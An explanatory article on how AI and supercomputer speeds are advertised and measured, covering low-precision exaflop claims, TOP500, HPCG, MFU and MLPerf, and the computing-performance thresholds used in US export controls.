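| Sparse FP4 | 2,359 |
| Dense FP4 | 1,180 |
| Dense FP8 | 590 |
| Dense FP16 | 295 |
| FP64 | 4.8 |

Nobody could have measured these speeds, because Nvidia's chips were not due until the first half of 2025. Oracle says in its disclaimer that the description of future products is not a commitment to deliver them.

The computing writer Doug Eadline objected to announcements like this in HPCwire. TechRadar's *How do these 'snort your coffee' numbers arise?* recounts that he called the term "AI zetaFLOPS" silly because "no AI was run on this unfinished machine". He also argued that only systems with verified FP64 results should count as exascale or zettascale. The first objection applies to any number format, since a peak calculated for an unfinished machine is no evidence that it will work well. Whether the second holds depends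 on what people use the machine for.

Eadline compared FP64 to a 4,000-pound car that gets 30 miles per gallon and FP4 to a car stripped down to 250 pounds that gets 480. The weights and mileages each differ by a factor of 16, as do the bit widths. The gap in peak speed on current chips is much larger than the analogy suggests. A B200's dense FP4 peak is over 240 times its FP64 peak.

A year later Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, with up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs and 16 zettaflop/s. The headline promised ten times the zettaflops, apparently compared with the first cluster, but 16 is less than seven times that cluster's 2.4. Oracle again did not state the number format. heise's *Zettascale10* explains that Oracle added up the GPUs' FP4 rates of 20 petaflop/s each, and Briefly's *Oracle aims to bring another 18 zettaFLOPS online in 2H 2026* identifies the rate as sparse.

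The FP64 peak depends on which Blackwell chip Oracle installs. It would be about 30 exaflop/s with 800,000 B200s, but just under 1 exaflop/s with the same number of B300s. A 16-zettaflop system could therefore fall short of exascale as the TOP500 measures it.

### Japan's FugakuNEXT

FugakuNEXT is the planned successor to the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The research institute RIKEN is developing it with Fujitsu and Nvidia and aims to start operating it around 2030. RIKEN (2025) calls it the first "Zetta-scale" supercomputer for scientific computing, although its forecast even in sparse FP8 is more than 600 exaflop/s, or 0.6 zettaflop/s.

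RIKEN is unusually open about the number formats. The table gives the minimum targets for the machine's GPUs, taken from *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025).

| Format | Target peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary circuits | 3.0 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 150 |
| FP8, dense | 300 |
| FP8, sparse | 600 |

An earlier version of the table, in Kondo (2025), *理化学研究所、富士通およびNVIDIAとの国際連携による「富岳NEXT」開発体制を始動*, gives an FP64 target of 2.6 exaflop/s. That figure may have been a mistake, because the next column puts the whole machine at 5.7 times Fugaku's 0.537 exaflop/s, which requires the GPUs to reach 3.0 exaflop/s.

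RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026) also sets a target of at least 50 exaflop/s for the speed achieved in real AI work. That is a third of the FP16 peak and a twelfth of the sparse FP8 peak. The other three announcements contain no comparable figure.

#### A second meaning of zettascale

Some of Matsuoka's slides refer to "effective zettascale", a measure of how quickly FugakuNEXT finishes a job compared with Fugaku. Lockwood reports how Matsuoka broke this down in a 2025 talk:

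- Faster hardware would contribute a factor of 10 to 20.
- Mixed precision or emulated FP64 would contribute a factor of 2 to 8.
- Surrogate models, neural networks trained to predict what a simulation would produce, would contribute a factor of 10 to 25.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 200, and multiplying the high ends gives 4,000. Matsuoka put the total at 200 to 1,000 times or more. Fugaku scores 0.442 exaflop/s on HPL, so reaching a zettaflop in this sense would take a speedup of about 2,260 times.

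This kind of zettaflop figure includes operations the machine never performed, because a surrogate model gets its speed by skipping most of the simulation's arithmetic. Skipping that work may be exactly what a scientist wants, provided the prediction is accurate enough. But the three factors can be multiplied together only for a program that can use all three, and a different program might benefit from just the first.

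RIKEN's announced goal for FugakuNEXT is more modest, at up to 100 times Fugaku's application performance. Hardware is expected to contribute a factor of more than 5 and software a factor of 10 to 20. Fugaku's hardware was about 40 times as fast as that of its predecessor, the K computer, but the new plan emphasizes software because progress in chip manufacturing has slowed and FugakuNEXT has to stay within about 40 megawatts.

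### Would FP64 be a better measure for AI?

Neural networks tolerate low precision, so a chip's FP64 speed has little to do with how fast it trains or runs a model. This gives the companies a reasonable defence for quoting low-precision figures. *Colossus versus El Capitan* calls FP64 "overkill" for training AI models on Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's xAI. Buntz objects to Google's comparison but accepts that AI often doesn't need the extra precision.

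Ranking AI chips by FP64 would put the H100 far ahead of the newer B300, which is faster for AI. The H100's FP64 peak is 56 times the B300's, but the B300 is more than twice as fast in FP16 and FP8. Kaplan notes in slides on zettascale computing that 64-bit operations provide a consistent basis for comparison, but they don't measure the circuits AI mainly uses.

This defence supports quoting the rate in the format a customer will use, which isn't always the lowest-precision format available. Nvidia lists different FP4 rates for training and for running models. A company that trains in BF16 would get at most 295 exaflop/s from Oracle's first zettascale cluster, an eighth of the advertised speed. Sparse rates are even harder to justify because they apply only to specially pruned models. The defence also doesn't cover Google's comparison with El Capitan, which used a low-precision rate for Google's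 machine and an FP64 rate for El Capitan.

### Why most AI clusters are missing from the TOP500

The TOP500 ranks only machines whose operators submit a result, and most owners of large AI clusters don't. An HPL run occupies the whole machine, which can't do paid work in the meantime. Aurora's run took 4 hours and 22 minutes. A run that long on 100,000 GPUs would use almost 440,000 GPU-hours, not counting the time engineers need for tuning. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as "a distraction" for private clusters. Argonne, a government laboratory, has made a similar choice with Aurora.

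Secrecy seems to be another reason some large clusters are missing from the TOP500. In a discussion of *AMD now has more compute on the top 500 than Nvidia*, an anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on machine-learning infrastructure wrote that several technology companies have clusters faster than anything on the list. The commenter added that these companies see no reason to submit results and that some want to hide how large their clusters are. This is weak evidence on its own, but Kaplan also notes that some systems capable of an FP64 exaflop may not be publicly advertised.

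Newer clusters might also score badly on LINPACK. 100,000 H100s have a theoretical FP64 peak of 6.7 exaflop/s, and would lead the list by a wide margin even at half that speed. The same number of B300s would have a peak of 0.12 exaflop/s. Matching LineShine's score would take at least 1.8 million B300s, because the rules don't allow emulated FP64.

Microsoft's Eagle is the best-known exception. Its HPL run on H100s placed third when it entered the list, and Lockwood's *CLSAC talk track* describes the run as a demonstration of what Microsoft could build. Eagle was seventh in June 2026, at 561.2 petaflop/s, according to Frontier Enterprise's *China's LineShine supercomputer debuts as TOP500 list's No. 1*. That score requires at least 8,400 H100s, far fewer than the clusters Oracle sells contain. SoftBank's CHIE-4 is another AI cluster on the list.

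The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, or 5.4 percent of the total. TOP500 called this the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects the record to AI data centres buying up new hardware. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of entries whether research centres bought fewer machines or operators submitted fewer results. China is one place where submissions are probably incomplete. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China has 18 systems on the list, against 163 for the United States.

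### Counting in H100-equivalents

To compare AI clusters that never run a common benchmark, researchers estimate their size from the chips inside them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects public information about chip numbers and models and expresses the totals in H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip ÷ peak rate of an H100)

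Both rates should be dense and in the same format. The result still depends on which format that is, as these ratios show.

| Chip | In FP64 | In FP16 | In FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MI300A | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Most chips equal the same number of H100s in FP16 as in FP8, because both rates have risen together. But a rack of 144 Rubin chips equals about 580 H100s in FP16 and 1,270 in FP8, so totals will be harder to interpret as Rubin chips become more common.

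In FP8, the Ironwood pod is equivalent to about 21,500 H100s, El Capitan to 44,600 and Oracle's first zettascale cluster to 298,000. These figures show the machines' relative sizes much better than 42.5, 1.7 and 2,400 exaflops do.

Epoch AI estimated that the 500 AI supercomputers in its 2025 dataset provided 10 to 20 percent of the total performance of such systems worldwide. The performance of the leading systems had doubled about every nine months since 2019. Counting individual clusters misses those that companies keep secret, so Epoch AI also estimates chip sales, partly from manufacturers' financial reports. In January 2026 it put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Oracle's cluster would be about 2 percent of that.

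Five American cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). The TOP500 includes very little of this capacity, although it does list Eagle, which belongs to one of the large cloud companies.

### National totals

Governments also set targets and publish totals in exaflops, and they don't all use the same number format. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold, to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. It is starting from about 21, the advertised speed of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips with H100-class GPUs, and multiplying that number by the sparse FP8 rate of 3.96 petaflop/s per chip gives 21.6 exaflop/s.

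If the target uses the same rate, 420 AI exaflops is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s, or roughly a third of Oracle's first zettascale cluster. The government could reach it with about 47,000 B200s. If it counted sparse FP4 operations instead, half as many B200s would be enough on paper, without changing the target's wording.

Chinese officials put the country's AI computing capacity at 90 exaflop/s at the end of 2024 and at 788 exaflop/s in June 2025. Capacity is unlikely to have grown almost ninefold in six months. Most of the increase probably reflects a switch from reporting FP32 performance to reporting FP16 performance.

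Comparing national totals with company announcements is just as risky. Oracle's announced 16 zettaflop/s for 800,000 GPUs is 20 times China's June 2025 total. The dense FP16 peak of 800,000 B200s is 1,800 exaflop/s, which is only 2.3 times the Chinese total if that total is also dense FP16.

### How to convert an AI exaflop figure

Anyone who knows how many chips a system has, and which model, can usually convert an announcement into a more comparable figure:

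1. Divide the advertised speed by the number of chips.
2. Look for the result on the chip's data sheet, to find the number format and whether the rate is dense or sparse.
3. Choose a format for the comparison that suits the intended work, and look up each chip's dense rate in it.
4. Multiply that rate by the number of chips.
5. Compare the result only with other theoretical peaks.

For Oracle's first zettascale cluster, the first two steps give 18 petaflop/s of sparse FP4 per B200. The remaining steps give these comparisons with El Capitan, calculated from 45,000 MI300A chips and the FP64 rate of their matrix units.

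| Basis | Oracle cluster (exaflop/s) | El Capitan (exaflop/s) | Oracle ÷ El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 2,400 (sparse FP4 peak) | 1.809 (measured FP64) | 1,327 |
| Dense FP8 peak | 590 | 88 | 6.7 |
| Dense FP16 peak | 295 | 44 | 6.7 |
| FP64 peak | 4.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

A chip's rate at each precision has to be looked up, because it can't be reliably inferred from the number of bits. Dividing Oracle's figure by 16, the ratio of 64 bits to 4, would suggest an FP64 peak of 150 exaflop/s, which is about 30 times too high. Halving the sparse rate gives the dense rate for the B200, but not for every chip.

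If the number or model of the chips is unknown, a system's peak in another format can only be given as a range. Zettascale10's FP64 peak, for example, could be anywhere from 1 to 30 exaflop/s. Some chips have no published rate in the desired format. Google's announcement gives no FP64 rate for Ironwood, so its figure can't be converted to FP64.

The conversion also can't turn a peak into a measured speed. The five exascale machines on the TOP500 list reached between 51 and 82 percent of their listed peaks on HPL, and an untested cluster could do worse. Adding up the peaks of individual chips assumes that the chips can all work on one problem, which is doubtful when they are in several data centres, as in Zettascale10. heise points out that Zettascale10's real performance depends partly on delays between the systems.

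Two machines with the same peak speed can also differ in memory, networks and energy use. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon argue in *Ride the Wave* that energy and data movement now limit computing more than peak speed does. They propose measuring the energy needed for each trustworthy result, which no one can calculate from a chip count and a data sheet.

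## Do these scores predict scientific or AI performance?

HPL, HPL-MxP and theoretical peaks all describe machines multiplying large matrices. How well they predict the speed of other work depends mainly on how much arithmetic that work does for each byte it fetches from memory.

### Arithmetic or memory

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between memory and the chip. A program can't run faster than the chip's arithmetic circuits, and it can't run faster than memory supplies the data:

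highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model because its graph slopes upwards and then goes flat. Each MI300A chip in El Capitan has a peak of 122.6 teraflop/s in FP64 matrix arithmetic and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second, so it needs about 23 operations per byte to reach that peak.

Adding two FP64 vectors takes one operation for every 24 bytes, because the chip reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector takes a multiplication and an addition for each nonzero entry. The chip fetches the 8-byte entry and usually a 4-byte index for its column, so it does two operations per 12 bytes. In HPL, with strips 384 columns wide as on Aurora, each update does 768 operations per matrix entry, and reading and writing that entry moves 16 bytes.

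| Task on an MI300A | Operations per byte | Limit set by memory (teraflop/s) | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two lists | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Sparse matrix times a list | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.7% |
| HPL matrix update | 48 | 254 | 100% |

Doubling the chip's FP64 circuits would double the limit for HPL and do nothing for the other two tasks.

Kashi, Koukpaizan and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* that most scientific simulations are limited by memory. Their examples include simulations of fluids, solids, heat, electromagnetism and plasma. Such programs mostly work with sparse matrices and don't use matrix units.

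### HPCG

Jack Dongarra, Michael Heroux and Piotr Luszczek designed the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) to represent this kind of work. It divides a block of space into a three-dimensional grid and calculates a value, such as a temperature, at every point. In each equation, 26 times a point's value minus the sum of its 26 nearest neighbours' values equals a specified number. Each row of the matrix holds the coefficients of one equation, so it has at most 27 nonzero entries, however large the grid.

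HPCG starts with a guess at the solution and improves it step by step, instead of factorizing the matrix. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which is related to GMRES but works only for symmetric matrices and doesn't need to store all its earlier directions. Each iteration multiplies the sparse matrix by a vector and computes dot products across the whole machine. It also applies a multigrid preconditioner, which sweeps through the grid and adjusts the value at each point to fit its neighbours. Multigrid repeats this on three coarser grids, where errors that extend over long distances are easier to remove. All the arithmetic has to be in FP64.

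In HPCG, processors exchange only the values on the surfaces of their blocks. A 320 × 320 × 320 block has 32.8 million points, but its six faces have only about 614,000, or 2 percent as many. Kashi and colleagues therefore expect memory to limit HPCG more than the network does.

The scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The last column is each machine's listed FP64 peak divided by the combined memory bandwidth of its chips, which gives the arithmetic intensity needed to reach that peak.

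| System | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG ÷ HPL | Operations per byte needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 15 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 12 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 17 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 9 |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% | 4.6 |

El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Each Fugaku chip has an FP64 peak of 3.4 teraflop/s and reads about a terabyte per second from memory, which is far more bandwidth relative to arithmetic speed than El Capitan has. Fugaku has about 159,000 of these chips, with a combined bandwidth about two-thirds of El Capitan's.

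CHIE-4 has a high ratio for a similar reason. Its Nvidia B200 GPUs have less than a third of the FP64 matrix peak of El Capitan's MI300A chips but 50 percent more memory bandwidth. On HPCG, CHIE-4 achieves about 0.9 teraflop/s per GPU and El Capitan about 0.4 per chip, so a buyer who compared the two chips by HPL score alone would choose the wrong one for this kind of simulation.

Aurora's ratio is low partly because its two runs used different shares of the machine. Intel said in 2024 that the HPCG run used only 39 percent of the machine, whereas the HPL run used 87 percent of the nodes. Scores also depend on software. Kashi and colleagues ran HPCG on nearly all of Frontier and got 10.4 petaflop/s, about a quarter less than the official score.

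HPL scores predict HPCG scores much better for machines built from the same chips. HPC7, an Italian system that also uses the MI300A, has 32 percent of El Capitan's HPL score and 34 percent of its HPCG score. LUMI, a Finnish machine of the same design as Frontier, has 28 percent of Frontier's HPL score and 33 percent of its HPCG score.

### HPG-MxP

HPCG doesn't allow low precision, even where a simulation could use it safely. *High-Performance GMRES Multi-Precision Benchmark* (Yamazaki, Loe and colleagues, 2023) presents HPG-MxP, a test that does. It uses the same grid as HPCG but solves the equations with GMRES, which also works for matrices that aren't symmetric. A run can use any number format for most of the work, but it must calculate the residual and update the solution in FP64.

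The benchmark penalizes low precision if it slows convergence. Before the timed run, an FP64 solver and a mixed-precision solver each reduce the error in the equations by a factor of a billion, normally on a single node. If the mixed-precision solver needs more iterations, the benchmark lowers the score in proportion. The timed run counts operations in every format equally, so the score is not an FP64 rate.

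Kashi and colleagues ran HPG-MxP on 9,408 of Frontier's nodes, using FP32 as the only low-precision format. Each of the 75,264 GPU units (half of an MI250X chip) had a block of 320³ points, for a total of about 2.5 trillion unknowns. They rewrote much of the original program. For instance, they sorted the points into eight groups, with no two neighbours in the same group, so that a GPU could adjust many points at once.

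The machine reached 17.23 petaflop/s, 1.6 times its speed with the team's own FP64 version. In the test run, the mixed-precision solver had needed 2,382 iterations, compared with 2,305 for FP64. The speedup already accounts for the resulting penalty of about 3 percent.

Frontier's HPL-MxP score, by comparison, is 8.4 times its HPL score. HPL-MxP benefits from faster arithmetic, while HPG-MxP gains almost entirely from moving fewer bytes. FP32 numbers are half as long as FP64 numbers, so that gain can't be much more than twofold. The sparse matrix also stores a 4-byte column index with each nonzero entry. The index doesn't shrink, so each entry goes from 12 bytes to 8, which limits the speedup to about 1.5 times. The orthogonalization step of GMRES uses vectors stored without indices, and it ran about twice as fast, although waiting for sums across the whole machine reduced that gain at full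 scale.

FP16 would cut each entry to 6 bytes, doubling the speed. Even if the values took up no space, the indices would limit the speedup to a factor of 3. In an early test on Nvidia A100 GPUs, Yamazaki and colleagues found that FP16 made each iteration 17 percent faster than FP64, compared with 10 percent for FP32, but it also increased the number of iterations. Their software was less optimized than the later Frontier version, so these figures probably understate what FP16 can do.

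The 1.6-fold speedup is good evidence for this type of solver, but a real simulation might gain less, because the test matrix is artificial and a more difficult one could need many more iterations in low precision. Kashi and colleagues also repeated the convergence test on up to 4,096 nodes and found a penalty of about 4 percent, close to the single-node result. At that scale, however, the FP64 solver stopped at its limit of 10,000 iterations, having reduced the error by a factor of about 87,000 rather than a billion. The large runs therefore measure how fast the machine performs iterations, not how long it takes to solve the problem.

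### How much of its peak a chip reaches in AI training

Training a large language model has a much higher arithmetic intensity than these simulations. The chips process thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so they use each of the model's parameters many times after fetching it.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a system's theoretical peak that goes into the arithmetic a model needs:

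MFU ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The formula leaves out a smaller amount of work that depends on the length of the text. Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on the PaLM language model. Programs often repeat some calculations to save memory, and MFU doesn't count the repeats.

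Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports MFU for its 405-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives enough information to estimate that model's MFU. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and processed 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, which works out to about 340 teraflop/s per GPU.

| Model | Chips | Format of the peak rate | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
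| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 H100 | BF16 | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 38 to 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | FP8 | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | BF16 | about 35% |

The two DeepSeek rows describe the same training run. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, so 17 percent is the fairer measure of how much of the hardware's speed it used. Switching to a faster format can shorten a run while lowering MFU, so the 17 percent figure doesn't mean the training was inefficient.

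The 16,384 H100s sustained about 6.6 exaflop/s in BF16, or 41 percent of their dense BF16 peak. Their sparse FP8 peak, the kind of rate that often appears in announcements, is 65 exaflop/s.

### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids the problem of counting operations by measuring time. Operators train a specified model on specified data until it reaches a target quality, such as a given accuracy at predicting unseen text. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the aim as measuring how fast systems reach that target.

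If the benchmark counted operations, a method would gain nothing by needing less arithmetic, and an FP4 operation would count the same as a BF16 one. When the benchmark measures the time to reach a training target, FP4 helps only if the model still learns well enough. If the lower precision makes training less effective, the machine needs more steps and loses some or all of its advantage.

The June 2026 results also show how much speed a large cluster can lose. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target on three cluster sizes.

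| Nvidia GB300 GPUs | Minutes to target | Speedup | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 1 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.8 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.7 | 276 |

With four times as many GPUs, and therefore four times the advertised exaflops, training was only 2.7 times as fast and used 46 percent more GPU time, although CoreWeave calls this scaling near-linear. Communication between GPUs probably accounts for some of the lost efficiency. Large clusters also tend to process more data between updates to the model, which can increase the total data needed to reach the same quality.

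The largest of these MLPerf runs used 276 GPU-hours, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train the original model, so it can't show how well a cluster keeps working for weeks. MLPerf also has no overall score. Results that NVIDIA (2026) lists from the same round include 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs and 17.1 minutes for FLUX.1, an image generator, on 512, and neither time is much help in predicting the other.

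### How closely does HPL-MxP resemble AI work?

HPL-MxP and AI training both spend most of their arithmetic multiplying dense matrices in low precision, usually summing the products in 32 bits, and both depend on matrix units. They can also reach similar shares of peak performance. El Capitan's HPL-MxP run reached an estimated 38 percent of the machine's FP16 peak, in the same range as Llama 3's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in BF16.

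The rest of the work in training differs from HPL-MxP. After each training step, thousands of chips have to combine their corrections to the model. In models like DeepSeek-V3, different parts of the network handle different tokens, so the chips also have to send tokens back and forth. HPL-MxP sends strips of one matrix across the machine and then refines its answer in FP64, which training doesn't do. Because of the 16-bit minimum, its score also doesn't measure the performance of the FP8 and FP4 circuits that many AI developers now use.

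HPL-MxP is an even poorer guide to how fast a machine runs trained language models. When a chip generates text for a single user, it reads every parameter the model uses for each new token and does only about two operations with each parameter. An FP8 parameter takes up one byte, so the chip does about two operations per byte, whereas an H100 needs about 580 to reach its peak. Companies raise this ratio by serving many users at once, but memory bandwidth often remains the limit. Lockwood notes that the 578 tokens per second the Chinese press reported for LineShine covers only token generation and depends on memory bandwidth rather than flop/s.

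LineShine ranked fourth on HPL-MxP in June 2026. Experts interviewed by Reuters said that leading the TOP500 didn't make it the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). The HPL-MxP result supports that conclusion, but the benchmark is less useful for ranking two AI clusters with similar chips, because networks, memory and software can determine which trains a model sooner.

### Should the TOP500 replace HPL?

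HPL's longest-standing advantage is its record of scores going back to 1993. The leading score has risen about 37-million-fold since then, from 60 gigaflop/s to 2.198 exaflop/s. No application has stayed the same for that long and remained a useful test of the largest machines. HPL also gives a single number that outsiders can partly check.

Yamazaki and colleagues mention that centres also use HPL to stress-test new systems. A long run keeps almost every chip busy and can expose slow nodes or unreliable links, but it puts less strain on memory bandwidth and barely tests storage.

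The argument against relying on HPL is that people buy computers to do other things. Dongarra warned in slides for a course at Argonne National Laboratory (2026) that comparisons of operation counts may not reflect the time needed to reach a solution. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon want new benchmarks to cover complete scientific projects. A climate test, for example, could combine a detailed simulation with AI models and incoming observations. It would measure the time and energy used, the data moved and the reliability of the forecast.

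Such a test would be more informative for a climate centre than for a laboratory that designs materials. Someone would have to choose the applications, update them as methods changed, and pay to adapt them to each machine. A low score could mean that the hardware was slow or that nobody had spent enough time on the software. Combining several results into one ranking would require weights, and people with different needs would disagree about them.

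A better benchmark may not lead to better machines. Yamazaki and colleagues say that HPCG was meant to encourage designs that run real applications well. In November 2021, the top five machines on HPCG achieved 1.9 to 3.6 percent of their HPL scores. The exascale machines that followed achieve about 1 percent or less. This fits Dongarra and colleagues' view that benchmarks are "mirrors, not levers", reflecting what manufacturers already build.

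Demand for AI hardware may do more to speed up memory-limited simulations than HPCG has. Nvidia's Rubin has about four times the memory bandwidth of the MI300A, presumably because running language models requires it. By the roofline formula, Rubin could multiply a sparse matrix by a vector about four times as fast, even though its native FP64 peak is only about a quarter of the MI300A's. A ranking based only on HPL would show that change as a decline.

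HPL is worth keeping for its historical record and as a test of large installations, but it should be reported alongside other scores. TOP500 already publishes HPCG and HPL-MxP results, but not for every system. JUPITER Booster, one of the five exascale machines, had no HPCG score as of June 2026.

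## How do export controls count computing speed?

Exporters have to know whether a chip or computer needs a licence before they ship it, so US export controls use theoretical peaks, which an exporter can work out from a data sheet. Exporters can't rely on an HPL score, because it exists only once someone has built the machine and agreed to run the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations, has three measures of theoretical peak.

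| Measure | Applies to | Number formats that count | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) | Whole computers | 64 bits or wider | 70 weighted teraflops |
| "Supercomputer" | Systems within a stated volume | FP64 and FP32 | 100 petaflop/s in FP64 or 200 in FP32 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Single chips | Any, multiplied by bit length | 4,800, or 1,600 for some chips |

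### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government's earlier measure, composite theoretical performance, gave credit for operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why several departments wanted to replace it. The old formula gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors and to specially ordered vector computers, which mattered more for national security. APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits:

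APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is one processor's peak FP64 rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly account for the share of its peak that each kind of processor reaches on real programs.

A processor with no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an R of zero, however fast it is in other formats, and a chip with very little FP64 hardware has a very low one. Eight H100s have a combined FP64 peak of 536 teraflop/s, which comes to 161 weighted teraflops even at the lower weight. Eight B300s are more than twice as fast as the H100s in FP16, but their combined FP64 peak is 9.6 teraflop/s, which comes to less than 9 weighted teraflops even at the higher weight. A server's CPUs would add a little to both totals, but not enough to bring the B300s near the limit of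 70.

APP remains in use for conventional computers. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors so that exporters can classify them.

### The definition of a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued in October of that year, began the agency's current controls on advanced chips for China. It also defined a "supercomputer" as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 petaflop/s in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is the volume of 400 racks measuring 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet each.

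The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 772* still contained the definition as of 11 August 2026. BIS issued another major rule in November, but its summary mentions no change to the definition.

An exporter needs a licence to supply items that it knows will help to build, run or maintain such a machine in China or another country under a US arms embargo. One company complained that this could block even a standard laptop. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the definition already gave clear technical parameters.

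The test uses theoretical capacity, so a machine with a peak of 120 petaflop/s counts as a supercomputer even if it would score only 80 on HPL. This suits a regulator, because the operators of these machines have no reason to submit a score. But another commenter pointed out that an operator can add chips later and cross the threshold without telling its suppliers. BIS answered that it expects exporters to assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, but doesn't expect them to collect statements from every computer user in China.

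In theory, about 1,500 H100s would reach the FP64 limit, compared with more than 83,000 B300s. But only 2,500 B300s are needed to reach the FP32 limit, because each chip's ordinary FP32 circuits still run at about 80 teraflop/s.

Each limit multiplied by its bit width gives 6,400 (100 × 64 and 200 × 32). By the same rule, the limit for FP16 would be 400 petaflop/s, which about 400 H100s would reach. However, the definition leaves out formats shorter than 32 bits, in which AI chips are fastest.

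The definition doesn't specify whether TF32, with its 19-bit arithmetic, counts as single precision. If it does, about 400 H100s meet the FP32 limit. The definition doesn't mention emulated FP64 either, so it is unclear which of Rubin's two advertised FP64 rates would apply.

### Total processing performance

The October 2022 rule also set a limit of 4,800 "bits x TOPS" for single chips. Several companies told BIS they couldn't work out how to calculate a chip's score. The rule didn't define "operation", and the industry had no consistent definition. One commenter thought the rule's reference to bitwise operations might cover any data processing, including the work of a network router.

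BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it in October 2023 with total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Under the technical notes to the chip controls, each multiply-add counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied, even if the chip adds up the products in 32 bits. Exporters use the highest theoretical rate for dense matrices, repeat the calculation for every format the chip supports and take the largest result.

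A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 300 trillion at 16 bits or 75 trillion at 64 bits. Nvidia's A100, at 312 teraflop/s in FP16, scores 4,992. For the H100, the calculation is:

- FP64: 67 × 64 = 4,288
- FP16: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Its TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the limit, although its FP64 rate alone would put it below the limit. The next table shows the same calculations for three newer chips, all of which support FP4.

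| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2,368 | 77 | 2,112 |
| FP16 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 64,000 |
| FP8 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 140,000 |
| FP4 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 140,000 or 200,000 |

The B200's rate doubles each time the number of bits halves, so all three short formats give the same TPP. The B300's TPP is 56 percent higher only because Nvidia enlarged its FP4 circuits. Rubin has two possible TPP values because its higher FP4 rate, which is for running models, may not qualify as dense.

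One commenter objected that a computer could now fall under both APP and the new chip limit, with no guidance on which applied. BIS answered that APP describes the combined performance of several chips, while TPP describes the performance of a single chip. BIS also created a separate classification for computers that fall under the APP entry and contain chips above the TPP limits.

### Chips designed to stay below the limits

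The 2022 limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but the same low-precision speed. In 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed, which made both chips subject to the controls.

BIS also added a measure called performance density to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

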